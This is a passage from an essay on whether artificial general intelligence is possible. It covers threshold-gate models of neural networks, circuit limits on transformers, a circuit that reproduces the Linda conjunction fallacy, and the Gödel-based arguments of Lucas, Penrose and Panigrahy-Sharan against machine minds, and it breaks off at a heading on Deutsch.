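McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or doesn't. Time in their model passes in steps, each the time a signal takes to cross from one neuron to the next. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier, but a single active inhibitory input stops it. They proved that every network of such neurons without loops computes an expression made from "and", "or" and "not". They also gave a method for building a network to compute any such expression, except those that are true when every input is silent, such as a plain "not", because nothing would excite the neuron.

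Modern threshold units avoid this problem by allowing a threshold of zero or less. In the definition that *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) gives, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₘ, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ

and outputs 0 otherwise. The weights w and the threshold θ are whole numbers. Three choices of weights and threshold give the basic gates.

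| Gate | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |

No single unit can compute XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Such a unit would have to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ would be above 0. It would also have to output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ would each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ would be at least 2θ, which is greater than θ, so the unit would incorrectly output 1 when both inputs are 1.

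Two layers solve the problem. The first layer contains an OR unit and an AND unit, each of which receives both inputs. The output unit gives the OR a weight of 1 and the AND a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 1. If exactly one input is 1, the total is 1 − 0 = 1 and the output unit fires. If both are 1, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and it doesn't fire.

Gates can compute any rule that turns a fixed number of bits into a yes or no. The method is to write out the truth table, build an AND gate (with NOTs where necessary) to recognise each line whose answer is yes, and join these gates with an OR. A rule with n inputs needs up to 2ⁿ AND gates, so the method is practical only when n is small.

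### From a modern network to gates

The units of a modern network can output numbers other than 0 and 1, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 8, so the whole network turns input bits into output bits. Its truth table would be too long to write out, since even a small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 2⁶²⁷² possible versions. The practical method is to convert the network one operation at a time.

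Adding two binary digits takes an XOR gate, which gives the digit to write down, and an AND gate, which gives the digit to carry. Five gates are enough to include a carry from the column to the right, so adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40 gates. A multiplier does long multiplication in binary, which *Every Weight Is a Path of Shared Discrete Decisions* (2026) describes as shifting and adding copies of one of the numbers. The most common activation function replaces negative totals with 0. One bit of each number records its sign, so the circuit only has to AND each remaining bit with the inverse of the sign bit.

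Suppose a small layer has 64 inputs and 32 units, with 8-bit inputs and weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts an 8-bit multiplier at 200 to 300 gates, and the estimate below uses 250. The running totals need up to 22 bits, and adding to them takes five gates per bit.

| Operation | Number | Gates for each | Gates in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply an input by a weight | 2,048 | 250 | 512,000 |
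| Add to a running total | 2,048 | 110 | 225,280 |
| Replace a negative total with 0 | 32 | 22 | 704 |

The layer needs about 740,000 gates. Engineers can use far fewer if the weights will never change. To multiply by 0.375, for example, a circuit can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Halving a binary number just moves its digits one place, which takes wires but no gates, so the multiplication needs only one adder. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* counts 16 gates for this, though at five gates per bit the adder would need about 40.

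The start-up Taalas has already built a language model into a chip in this way. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, and the chip has around 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Taalas says the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The chip stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits (Willison, 2026), so it reproduces a coarsely rounded version of the model.

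The chip has fewer than seven transistors per weight, too few to give every weight its own multiplier. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that even multiplying by a fixed 4-bit number takes 42.5 transistors on average. The paper describes one way to use fewer multipliers. Because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, a circuit can first add up all the inputs that have the same weight and then multiply the total once.

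An exact copy also has to reproduce the network's rounding. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that when a computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. If it keeps two significant digits, adding 0.4 to 10 and then adding another 0.4 gives 10, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 10 gives 10.8, which rounds to 11. The circuit must therefore add in the same order as the original program.

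### How feedback becomes memory

A circuit without loops always gives the same output for the same input, whatever happened before. McCulloch and Pitts noticed that loops remove this restriction, because activity can go round a loop indefinitely and so preserve a trace of the past. The simplest case is a neuron that excites itself. If x is its outside input and m is 1 when it fires, then

m at the next step = (m now) OR (x now).

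If x is 1 even once, m becomes 1 and stays there, so the neuron stores a record that the event happened. In a computer chip, a memory cell holds m, and a clock sets when the cell updates. Any network with feedback can be rewritten as a loop-free circuit plus memory cells that return some of the circuit's outputs as inputs at the next clock tick.

A logic circuit can also reproduce learning. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network with fixed connections and extra loops could replace one whose connections change with experience. A modern designer would store the weights in memory cells and add a second circuit to update them.

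They also stated that a network with a tape it can read and write can compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. Without the tape it can compute only some of them. The 2026 paper *Position* describes a related limit. A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, while a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length, so theorists study families of circuits with one for each length. This distinction matters less for real machines, since every physical computer has finite memory and receives a limited number of bits at each tick.

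### Networks trained as gates

Researchers can also train a circuit directly. The usual training method reduces a network's errors through tiny changes to its weights. This doesn't work for gates, because there is nothing between an AND and an OR. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, solved this by making gates fractional during training. Inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, AND becomes a × b, and OR becomes a + b − a × b. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and OR gives 0.98.

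There are 16 possible gates with two inputs. Each position in the network starts as a weighted mixture of all 16, and training adjusts the weights. A position that is half AND and half OR would output 0.85 in the example. When training ends, each position keeps only the gate with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary logic circuit. A circuit that classifies pictures of digits has a group of output gates for each digit from 0 to 9, and its answer is the digit whose group outputs the most 1s.

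The original networks had fixed random wiring, which was poorly suited to images. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) applied the same small trees of gates at every position in an image, so a tree could detect a pattern wherever it occurred. They also had each gate start out mostly passing on one of its inputs, which helped signals survive through many layers. Without this change, the accuracy of one network fell from 85% to 76%.

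Later researchers trained the wiring as well. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports that learned wiring raised accuracy on small colour photographs from 44% to 52% with 8,000 gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports high accuracy on handwritten digits with only 16,000 gates. The table gives results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries).

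| Network | Test | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | MNIST | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* | MNIST | 16,000 | 98.92% |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| *LILogic Net* | CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 52.27% |
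| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 86.29% |

Training a logic circuit directly can require far fewer gates than converting a conventional network. In a 2024 comparison by Petersen and colleagues, a conventional network with one-bit weights reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as their largest directly trained circuit, but after conversion it needed 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many as that circuit.

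Making these networks larger is harder. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy soon stopped improving as they added gates, because many of the new gates duplicated existing ones. Sending each image to a specialised group of gates raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.6% to 70.3% in one comparison, but adding layers did not help. They acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate than standard designs, and that building one on the scale of a large language model remains difficult.

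Part of the difficulty seems to come from the training method. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the use of 16 adjustable numbers for each gate. The truth table of a two-input gate has only four rows, so their version uses four numbers per gate. It needed 8.5 times fewer training steps.

These problems affect direct training, not the conversion of an existing network. The model in the Taalas chip was trained in the ordinary way before it was converted into a circuit. But the trained gates do add to the reply to argument B. Nobody gave these circuits rules for recognising a handwritten 7, yet they consist entirely of gates whose rules fit in four lines.

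### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. It limits how many operations can happen one after another. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have little depth for their size because they process all the tokens of a text in parallel and have the same number of layers however long the text is.

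Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit of threshold gates can reproduce one pass of a transformer, and that the circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. They assumed that for a text of n tokens, the transformer's numbers have c × log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. If n is 1,024 and c is 2, each number has 20 bits, so the truth table for an operation on one number has 2²⁰ lines, which is n². That is few enough for the circuit to look up the answer in three layers of gates. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, also requires adding up n numbers. Threshold gates with unlimited inputs can do this at a fixed depth, a. A transformer with d layers then needs a circuit of depth

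3 + (9 + 2a) × d,

and n does not appear in the formula.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. If TC⁰ leaves out some of the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in a single pass. This limit applies only to long enough inputs, so a transformer might still solve every system it is given in practice. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to convert a transformer into a circuit.

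Merrill and Sabharwal excluded transformers that read their own output, but language models do this whenever they write out intermediate steps before answering. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, for any T that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time. To compute (NOT x₁) AND x₂ with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it writes 1 for the NOT gate, then reads that 1 together with x₂ and writes 1 for the AND gate. Each step is a shallow computation that can use the results of all the previous steps.

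The researchers tested this on a task similar to following a ball under one of five cups through a long series of shuffles. Small transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Those that wrote down the result of each shuffle could solve the task. The researchers had supplied the correct intermediate steps during training, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer would discover them by itself.

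The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little computational power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, those numbers are about 10 and 1,000. If each step is a single bit, ten steps have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and a shallow circuit could check them all at once.

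The TC⁰ result is therefore weak evidence against AGI, because it limits only one kind of network, and only when that network has to answer immediately. People are also limited when they have to answer immediately. For example, they can't multiply two ten-digit numbers.

### A circuit that misjudges Linda

Most students in Tversky and Kahneman's study thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A small circuit can make the same mistake. It receives three bits that record whether a person likes working with figures, is outspoken, and joins demonstrations. It compares them with stereotypes of a bank teller and a feminist bank teller, and counts the matches with each.

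| Feature | Linda | Bank teller | Match? | Feminist bank teller | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes figures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outspoken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joins demonstrations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0 | | 2 |

Where a stereotype has a 1, the person's bit shows whether she matches it. Where it has a 0, a NOT gate reverses the bit. The bank teller stereotype therefore needs two NOT gates. Counting three bits takes five gates, so the two counts take ten. Another seven gates compare the scores and output 1 if the feminist bank teller score is higher. In binary, Linda scores 00 for bank teller and 10 for feminist bank teller, so the circuit outputs 1. If someone uses this output to judge which description is more probable, the answer breaks the conjunction rule.

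All 19 gates work correctly, and the counts are right. The circuit makes a mistake because the gates together compare resemblances, when the question was about probabilities. For a quiet woman who likes figures and avoids demonstrations, the scores are 3 and 1, and the circuit ranks the descriptions correctly. It breaks the rule for two of the eight possible descriptions, both of people who are outspoken and keen on demonstrations. A circuit that always obeyed the rule would be simpler, since it could output 0 for everyone.

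On Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people answer by resemblance, as the circuit does. So if the circuit makes no mistake because it only measures resemblance, and the error comes from treating its output as a judgement of probability, then the students made no mistake either.

The example shows that a system made of logical parts can give irrational answers. So a machine made of logic gates wouldn't have to think like a logician, and the errors people make in experiments aren't evidence that brains work in a way logic can't describe. The example doesn't show that brains do consist of logical parts, because many other mechanisms could produce the same answer.

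McCulloch and Pitts had already designed a logical network that produces a false sensation. A cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, while a longer touch feels cold. In their network, the neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. A cold touch that lasts one step therefore produces a false sensation of warmth and no sensation of cold. Under these rules, a longer touch would also end in a moment of false warmth, although McCulloch and Pitts wrote that it should produce only cold.

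### What the rewriting leaves open

Rewriting a network as gates doesn't make it understandable. Even the Linda circuit becomes harder to interpret when an engineer simplifies it. Both stereotypes include a liking for figures, so that feature never affects the comparison. The feminist bank teller wins only if the person is outspoken and joins demonstrations, so all 19 gates reduce to a single AND gate. Nothing about that gate suggests bank tellers, stereotypes or probability. A layer with 740,000 gates is no easier to read than the table of weights it came from.

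An observer also can't infer the circuit from its behaviour. McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many networks compute any given expression. Someone who saw only the answers about Linda couldn't tell whether one gate or 19 had produced them.

Rewriting a network as a logic circuit also doesn't help find the right circuit. Even with the wiring fixed, a network of 384,000 gates has 16 options for each gate, or about 10 to the power 462,000 possible versions. One of them might do something remarkable, but we would still need a way to find it. Petersen and colleagues found good circuits by training, but the conversion from networks to gates doesn't guarantee that training would find one with general intelligence.

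Real neurons are less like logic circuits than artificial ones are. McCulloch and Pitts wrote of their fixed networks that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought that temporary changes in a neuron's responsiveness depended on continuous changes in its threshold, which were related to electrical and chemical quantities. A circuit can record such a quantity only to a limited number of digits. If random noise in a neuron hides any difference smaller than a thousandth of the quantity's normal range, ten bits are enough to record everything that could reliably affect what the neuron does. But if arbitrarily small differences could change what a person thinks, no finite circuit would reproduce the brain exactly.

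## Whether Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond machines

Logic circuits, Turing machines and computers running neural networks all work by exact steps. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of exact rules for proving statements about whole numbers leaves some true statements unproved. Some philosophers and scientists have concluded that people can see truths no machine can reach. Their reasoning would give argument B the mathematical proof it lacks, but it works only if people are consistent and know that they are.

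### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms (the statements it starts from) and exact rules for deriving new statements. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

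Benacerraf (2003) sketches Gödel's method in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967. The first step is to turn statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The codes for "0 = 0" are then 1, 2 and 1, and using them as powers of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. No other formula has this number, because every number breaks down into primes in only one way. Proofs get numbers too, so whether a given number encodes a proof of a given formula becomes a question about two numbers, which the system can express in arithmetic.

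Gödel then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to this:

"No number is the code of a proof of G."

G means that the system has no proof of G. Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. That would prove that G is false, so the system would have proved both G and its negation. A consistent system can't do this, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

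This reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. The system can prove this conditional statement itself. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the first theorem to argue against the view that minds are machines. His argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) has three premises.

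- L1. A machine that could do everything a mind can would correspond to a formal system capable of arithmetic.
- L2. If such a machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
- L3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
- L4. Therefore no machine can do everything a human mind can.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if the argument works, no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. L1 is reasonable for digital computers, since for every formal system some Turing machine prints exactly its theorems, and the reverse also holds. L2 is Gödel's theorem.

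An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The same happens if she adds a procedure that supplies such sentences endlessly. Turing had remarked in 1950 that catching out one machine would be a "petty triumph", because another machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that he didn't need to show that minds are superior, because a machine that fails at even one thing a mind can do isn't a complete model of that mind. This is a fair reply to Turing, but it depends on L3.

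### Being consistent and knowing it

A machine can prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system of arithmetic. But if the machine is a complete model of her own mind, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent. L3 therefore contains two hidden premises, that people are consistent and that they know it.

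Human irrationality casts doubt on both. People contradict themselves, and they break the rules of probability even when they are betting real money. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets a system prove anything. Suppose a system proves both "2 is even" and "2 is not even". From the first statement it can derive "2 is even or 3 is even". The second statement rules out the first half, so the system can prove "3 is even". An inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence in the same way. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones.

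Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. An inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice that it contradicts another. He compared their lapses to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He also considered a machine that, whenever it had proved both a statement and its negation, rejected the one with the longer proof. He thought such a machine too arbitrary to resemble a mind, since a reasonable person doesn't accept a form of argument in one case and refuse it in another just to avoid trouble.

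Lucas is right that people don't believe everything. But someone can hold contradictory beliefs without concluding that the Moon is made of cheese, because she would first have to combine those beliefs and follow their consequences, and nobody has time to follow them all. A computer program can leave consequences undrawn too. People also do what Lucas considered unreasonable, as when they respect the conjunction rule in one version of a question and ignore it in another.

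On the second hidden premise, Lucas argued that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system. He said people can give informal reasons for thinking themselves consistent, and must assume they are in order to think at all. But they can assume this without knowing it. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought he had put arithmetic on a secure basis until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his axioms in 1902.

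### A machine that is allowed to make mistakes

Turing answered this kind of argument in a 1947 lecture, fourteen years before Lucas published his. He imagined a critic who objects that no machine can decide with certainty, for every formula of certain systems, whether it is provable. The machine must sometimes fail to answer, the critic says, while a mathematician would look for new methods and should eventually decide. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could occasionally give a wrong answer rather than none, as mathematicians do when they try out new methods. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

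In a report the following year, he illustrated the point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. As a schoolboy, Gauss had to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. He wrote down 483 at once, presumably by noticing that the numbers rise in equal steps. Turing imagined a later exercise, 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in which the ninth number is 112 instead of the expected 111. Gauss might use his shortcut and answer 1,887, when the correct total is 1,888. Less intelligent children, adding the numbers one by one, would probably not make that mistake.

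A machine can do more if it is allowed to be wrong for a while. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. But a machine could start by answering that a program runs forever, then run the program and change its answer if the program stops. If the program stops after a million steps, the machine is wrong until then and right afterwards, and if it never stops, the machine was right from the start. The machine therefore always settles on the correct answer, but while a program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the current answer is final.

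Lucas claimed that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. A machine that revises its answers about consistency is a counterexample to the way he applied them. It starts by answering that a formal system is consistent, searches through the system's proofs, and changes its answer if it finds a contradiction. It therefore settles on the right answer about the consistency of every formal system, and hence about all the Gödel sentences Lucas had in mind. Gödel's theorem applies to what a machine can assert without ever taking anything back. More complicated questions remain beyond this machine, including some about which answers it will settle on.

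### Which machine a person might be

Benacerraf finds an ambiguity in what the machine supposedly can't do. Gödel's theorem prevents the machine from proving its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, but Lucas can't do that either. He may be able to argue for the sentence informally, but it isn't clear that the theorem prevents the machine from doing the same.

Lucas could reply that everything Maud asserts, including her informal arguments, should count as a theorem of her system. But then he would have to know that all her assertions are consistent, which is much harder to establish than the consistency of a few axioms of arithmetic.

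Benacerraf also pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes that if I am a machine, I can know which machine I am. The logician Stewart Shapiro agrees. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), a message to a mailing list for logicians, he says the argument shows only that if an idealised version of me is a particular Turing machine, I can't prove with mathematical certainty that I am that machine. I might still have very good evidence that I am. A mathematician could in principle learn from a brain scan which program describes her reasoning, just as she can learn her blood group from a blood test.

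Gödel made essentially the same point in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that people can never solve. One problem of this type, which people have solved, is whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a whole-number solution (it does). The reasoning is that if everything mathematicians could ever prove were the output of a consistent machine, that machine would have a Gödel sentence, which would amount to a problem of this kind that no mathematician could solve.

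Gödel favoured the first option, but his theorem doesn't decide between them. The second option isn't absurd. Mathematicians, and lately AI programs, have proved many long-open conjectures, but this doesn't mean they could solve every problem. The either-or also assumes that human mathematics is consistent, and neither option follows if it isn't.

### Penrose's two arguments

The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the case against machines in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers's *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) separates two arguments in the later book. In the first, F is any formal system that might describe human mathematical reasoning. Penrose calls a system sound if it proves only truths.

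- P1. We know that our reasoning is sound.
- P2. We know that F captures our reasoning.
- P3. Therefore we know that F is sound, and that its Gödel sentence is true.
- P4. F cannot prove that sentence.
- P5. Therefore F does not capture our reasoning after all.

Chalmers rejects P2. Nobody can discover by introspection which formal system she is, and learning it from a brain scan would involve no contradiction, because the scan is information from outside F. It follows only that people don't reason by an algorithm they know to be sound. They might still use a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound.

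Penrose thought they could tell by inspecting F's axioms and rules one at a time and seeing that each was valid. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, with no neat list of axioms. Nobody could look through the 740,000 gates of even a small neural-network layer and see that they lead only to true conclusions.

Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, accepted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but found it implausible. He argued that natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our ancestors had no use for it. He thought selection had favoured a general quality of understanding instead. This is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that the general quality can't be computational.

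His second argument avoids P2 by merely supposing that I am F. If I am, F must be sound, because I trust my own reasoning. F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. I have just worked this out from the supposition that I am F, and F′ can prove anything I can work out that way. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F, and since F could be any formal system, I am not a machine.

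Chalmers found no obvious mistake in this argument and concluded that the problem was P1. He showed that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner who isn't a machine. Let K be the sentence "I do not believe K". A reasoner sees that if she believed K, she would know that she believed it, and so would believe that K was false. Since she is certain that she never contradicts herself, she concludes that she doesn't believe K. But that is what K means, so she now believes K and has contradicted herself.

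Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it is limited to statements that a particular program never stops. He imagined an oracle that is always right about such statements and trusts itself about them. K isn't a statement of this kind for the oracle, so no contradiction arises. But the oracle isn't a computer, and for a computer K amounts to "this program never prints K", which is a statement of this kind. The example shows that a being with non-computable powers could be certain of its own soundness, but the dispute is about whether people have either the powers or the certainty. Someone who thinks people are machines can say that people have good reason to trust their mathematics but are sometimes wrong.

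Penrose then claims that brains must use physics that no algorithm can simulate. He expects this physics to come from a theory that unites quantum physics with the physics of larger objects, though he admitted that nobody had yet discovered one. He suggests that the relevant processes occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. As Chalmers says, readers who don't find the Gödel arguments convincing have little reason to accept these ideas.

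Even if Penrose were right about the physics, AGI might still be possible, because engineers could try to build a device that used the same processes. Lucas accepted that people might one day create a mind from a very complicated system of valves and relays, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

### Whether idealised mathematicians rescue the argument

Lucas and Penrose both answer the objection that humans make mistakes by saying that they mean an idealised mathematician. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a later defence of his argument, Lucas (2003) sets aside the shortness of human life and allows other mathematicians to help find the Gödel sentence. He is concerned with what a mind *could* do, which no finite record of its achievements can capture. Penrose says that mathematicians' mistakes are correctable in principle, and that his argument is about what they could come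 to see by correct reasoning.

We can fairly ignore a mathematician's limits of time and memory if we do the same for the machine, and a Turing machine already has an endless tape. We can't ignore her mistakes on the same grounds, because with more time she may find some of them but also confirm others or make new ones. Removing them all requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on her judgement. No computer can match the always-correct reasoner that results, but we can conclude little from this about the real mathematician.

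Penrose anticipated this objection. He conceded that it might not seem unreasonable to suppose that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. But he asked how mere computers could come to approximate such an ideal. The machine that keeps revising its answers about other programs is one example of how. It eventually settles on the correct answer to each question, even though no algorithm can produce the complete list of correct answers.

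He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. But science can tolerate some errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Scientists need most mathematical results to be right and errors to be discoverable, which is a weaker requirement than soundness.

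Even with the idealisation, the argument therefore still fails as an objection to AGI. A machine has to match people as they are, including their mistakes. Requiring it to match someone who never errs relies again on A1, the false premise that general intelligence requires ideal rationality.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A more recent theorem makes reliability part of its definitions instead of assuming that human minds are reliable. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers AI systems that either answer a question or reply "don't know", and defines three properties.

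- Accurate: the system never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. If it works partly at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- Trusted: everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. Their reasons don't matter, and they may be mistaken.
- Human-level: whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

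They prove that no system can have all three. The main proof concerns checking whether a computer program is well-behaved, meaning that it eventually stops whatever input it receives. They use the AI system, A, to construct a "Gödel program", which takes as input another program, P, and a trace, T, which is supposed to be a record of A examining P. The Gödel program works as follows.

1. Check that every step in T is one that A could take when examining P. If not, stop.
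2. Check that T ends with the verdict "well-behaved". If not, stop.
3. Check that P accepts pairs like (P, T) as input. If not, stop.
4. Run P on the pair (P, T), then give a different output from P's. If P outputs 7, for example, output 8.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, the Gödel program is well-behaved. The checks in steps 1 to 3 always finish. The program reaches step 4 only if A has judged P to be well-behaved. If A is accurate, P will stop, and so will the Gödel program.

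The second lemma is that A can never judge the Gödel program to be well-behaved. Suppose A did, and let T be the record of that judgment. If we give the Gödel program a copy of itself together with T, the input passes every check. At step 4 the program therefore runs itself on the same input and has to give an output different from its own, which is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma without requiring A to be accurate, but the lemma needs that condition. If A wrongly answered "well-behaved", the Gödel program would keep calling itself forever without producing an output, so there would be no contradiction.

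The theorem follows from the two lemmas. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so the first lemma gives them a short proof that the Gödel program is well-behaved. A can't give that answer. If A is accurate and trusted, people can provably solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not human-level.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through networks, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful. In one version, A must judge whether a program will stop within a time limit, such as a trillion steps. They construct a program for which people who trust A can quickly prove that it will not. But A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost a trillion steps itself.

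### Why people are not exempt

The theorem shows that an outsider who assumes a system is accurate can answer a question that the system cannot, and the outsider need not be human. A second computer that assumes A is accurate can follow the first lemma and give the right answer about A's Gödel program.

People can be in A's position too. Suppose someone asks, "Will Anna answer no to this question?" If Anna says no, she is wrong, because she has just answered no. If she says yes, she is also wrong. If she never gives false answers, she has to stay silent. Ben, who trusts her to be accurate, can work this out and correctly answer no. This doesn't make Ben more intelligent than Anna, and she could answer the same question about him.

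Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and they don't claim that people are superior to machines in general. They accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Engineers could train a new version of A to answer the old version's Gödel program, though the new version would have a Gödel program of its own. Their definition of "human-level" is stricter in one respect than AGI requires, because the system must have a chance of solving *every* problem that any person can provably solve, which no individual can do.

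A machine that makes mistakes as people do isn't accurate, so the theorem doesn't stop it from being human-level. The definition is so easy to satisfy that even a coin toss would count as human-level at this task, since it would have a 50% chance of correctly saying whether any given program is well-behaved. The theorem therefore doesn't tell us how good a fallible machine could be, but it does imply that anyone who assumes a human-level machine is never wrong is mistaken.

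Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that may sometimes be wrong but have to be calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" in a proportion p of its attempts at a question about a program, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They show that for any calibrated system that always finishes running, there is a program that provably has at least a 99% chance of halting, but on which the system always abstains. Calibration is a looser standard than accuracy but still demanding, because it applies to every program separately, not just on average. Doctors who estimate a 95% chance of disease when the real chance is 2% fall well short of a similar standard, and this version of the theorem would not apply to a machine with the same failing either.

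## Whether the brain shows that a thinking machine can be built

Even if Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine that matches the human mind, that doesn't show one is possible. The main positive argument for AGI starts from the fact that general intelligence already exists in the human brain, an organ weighing about 1.4 kilograms.

- E1. The human brain is a physical system.
- E2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
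- E3. A computer can reproduce whatever a physical system does.
- E4. Therefore a computer can have general intelligence.

Few people in this debate deny E1 or E2. If a brain can't think without a body and other people, the argument can include them, because they are physical too. E1 and E2 establish only that some physical object can be generally intelligent, so the case for computers depends on E3.

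The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defended E3 in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He concluded that AGI "must be possible" because, given enough time and memory, a program can imitate anything the laws of physics make an object do, in any level of detail. That condition matters, since a computer could also play perfect chess with enough time and memory. If simulating a brain took more memory than the universe could hold, E3 would be true but useless for building an AGI.

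### Deutsch's physical principle

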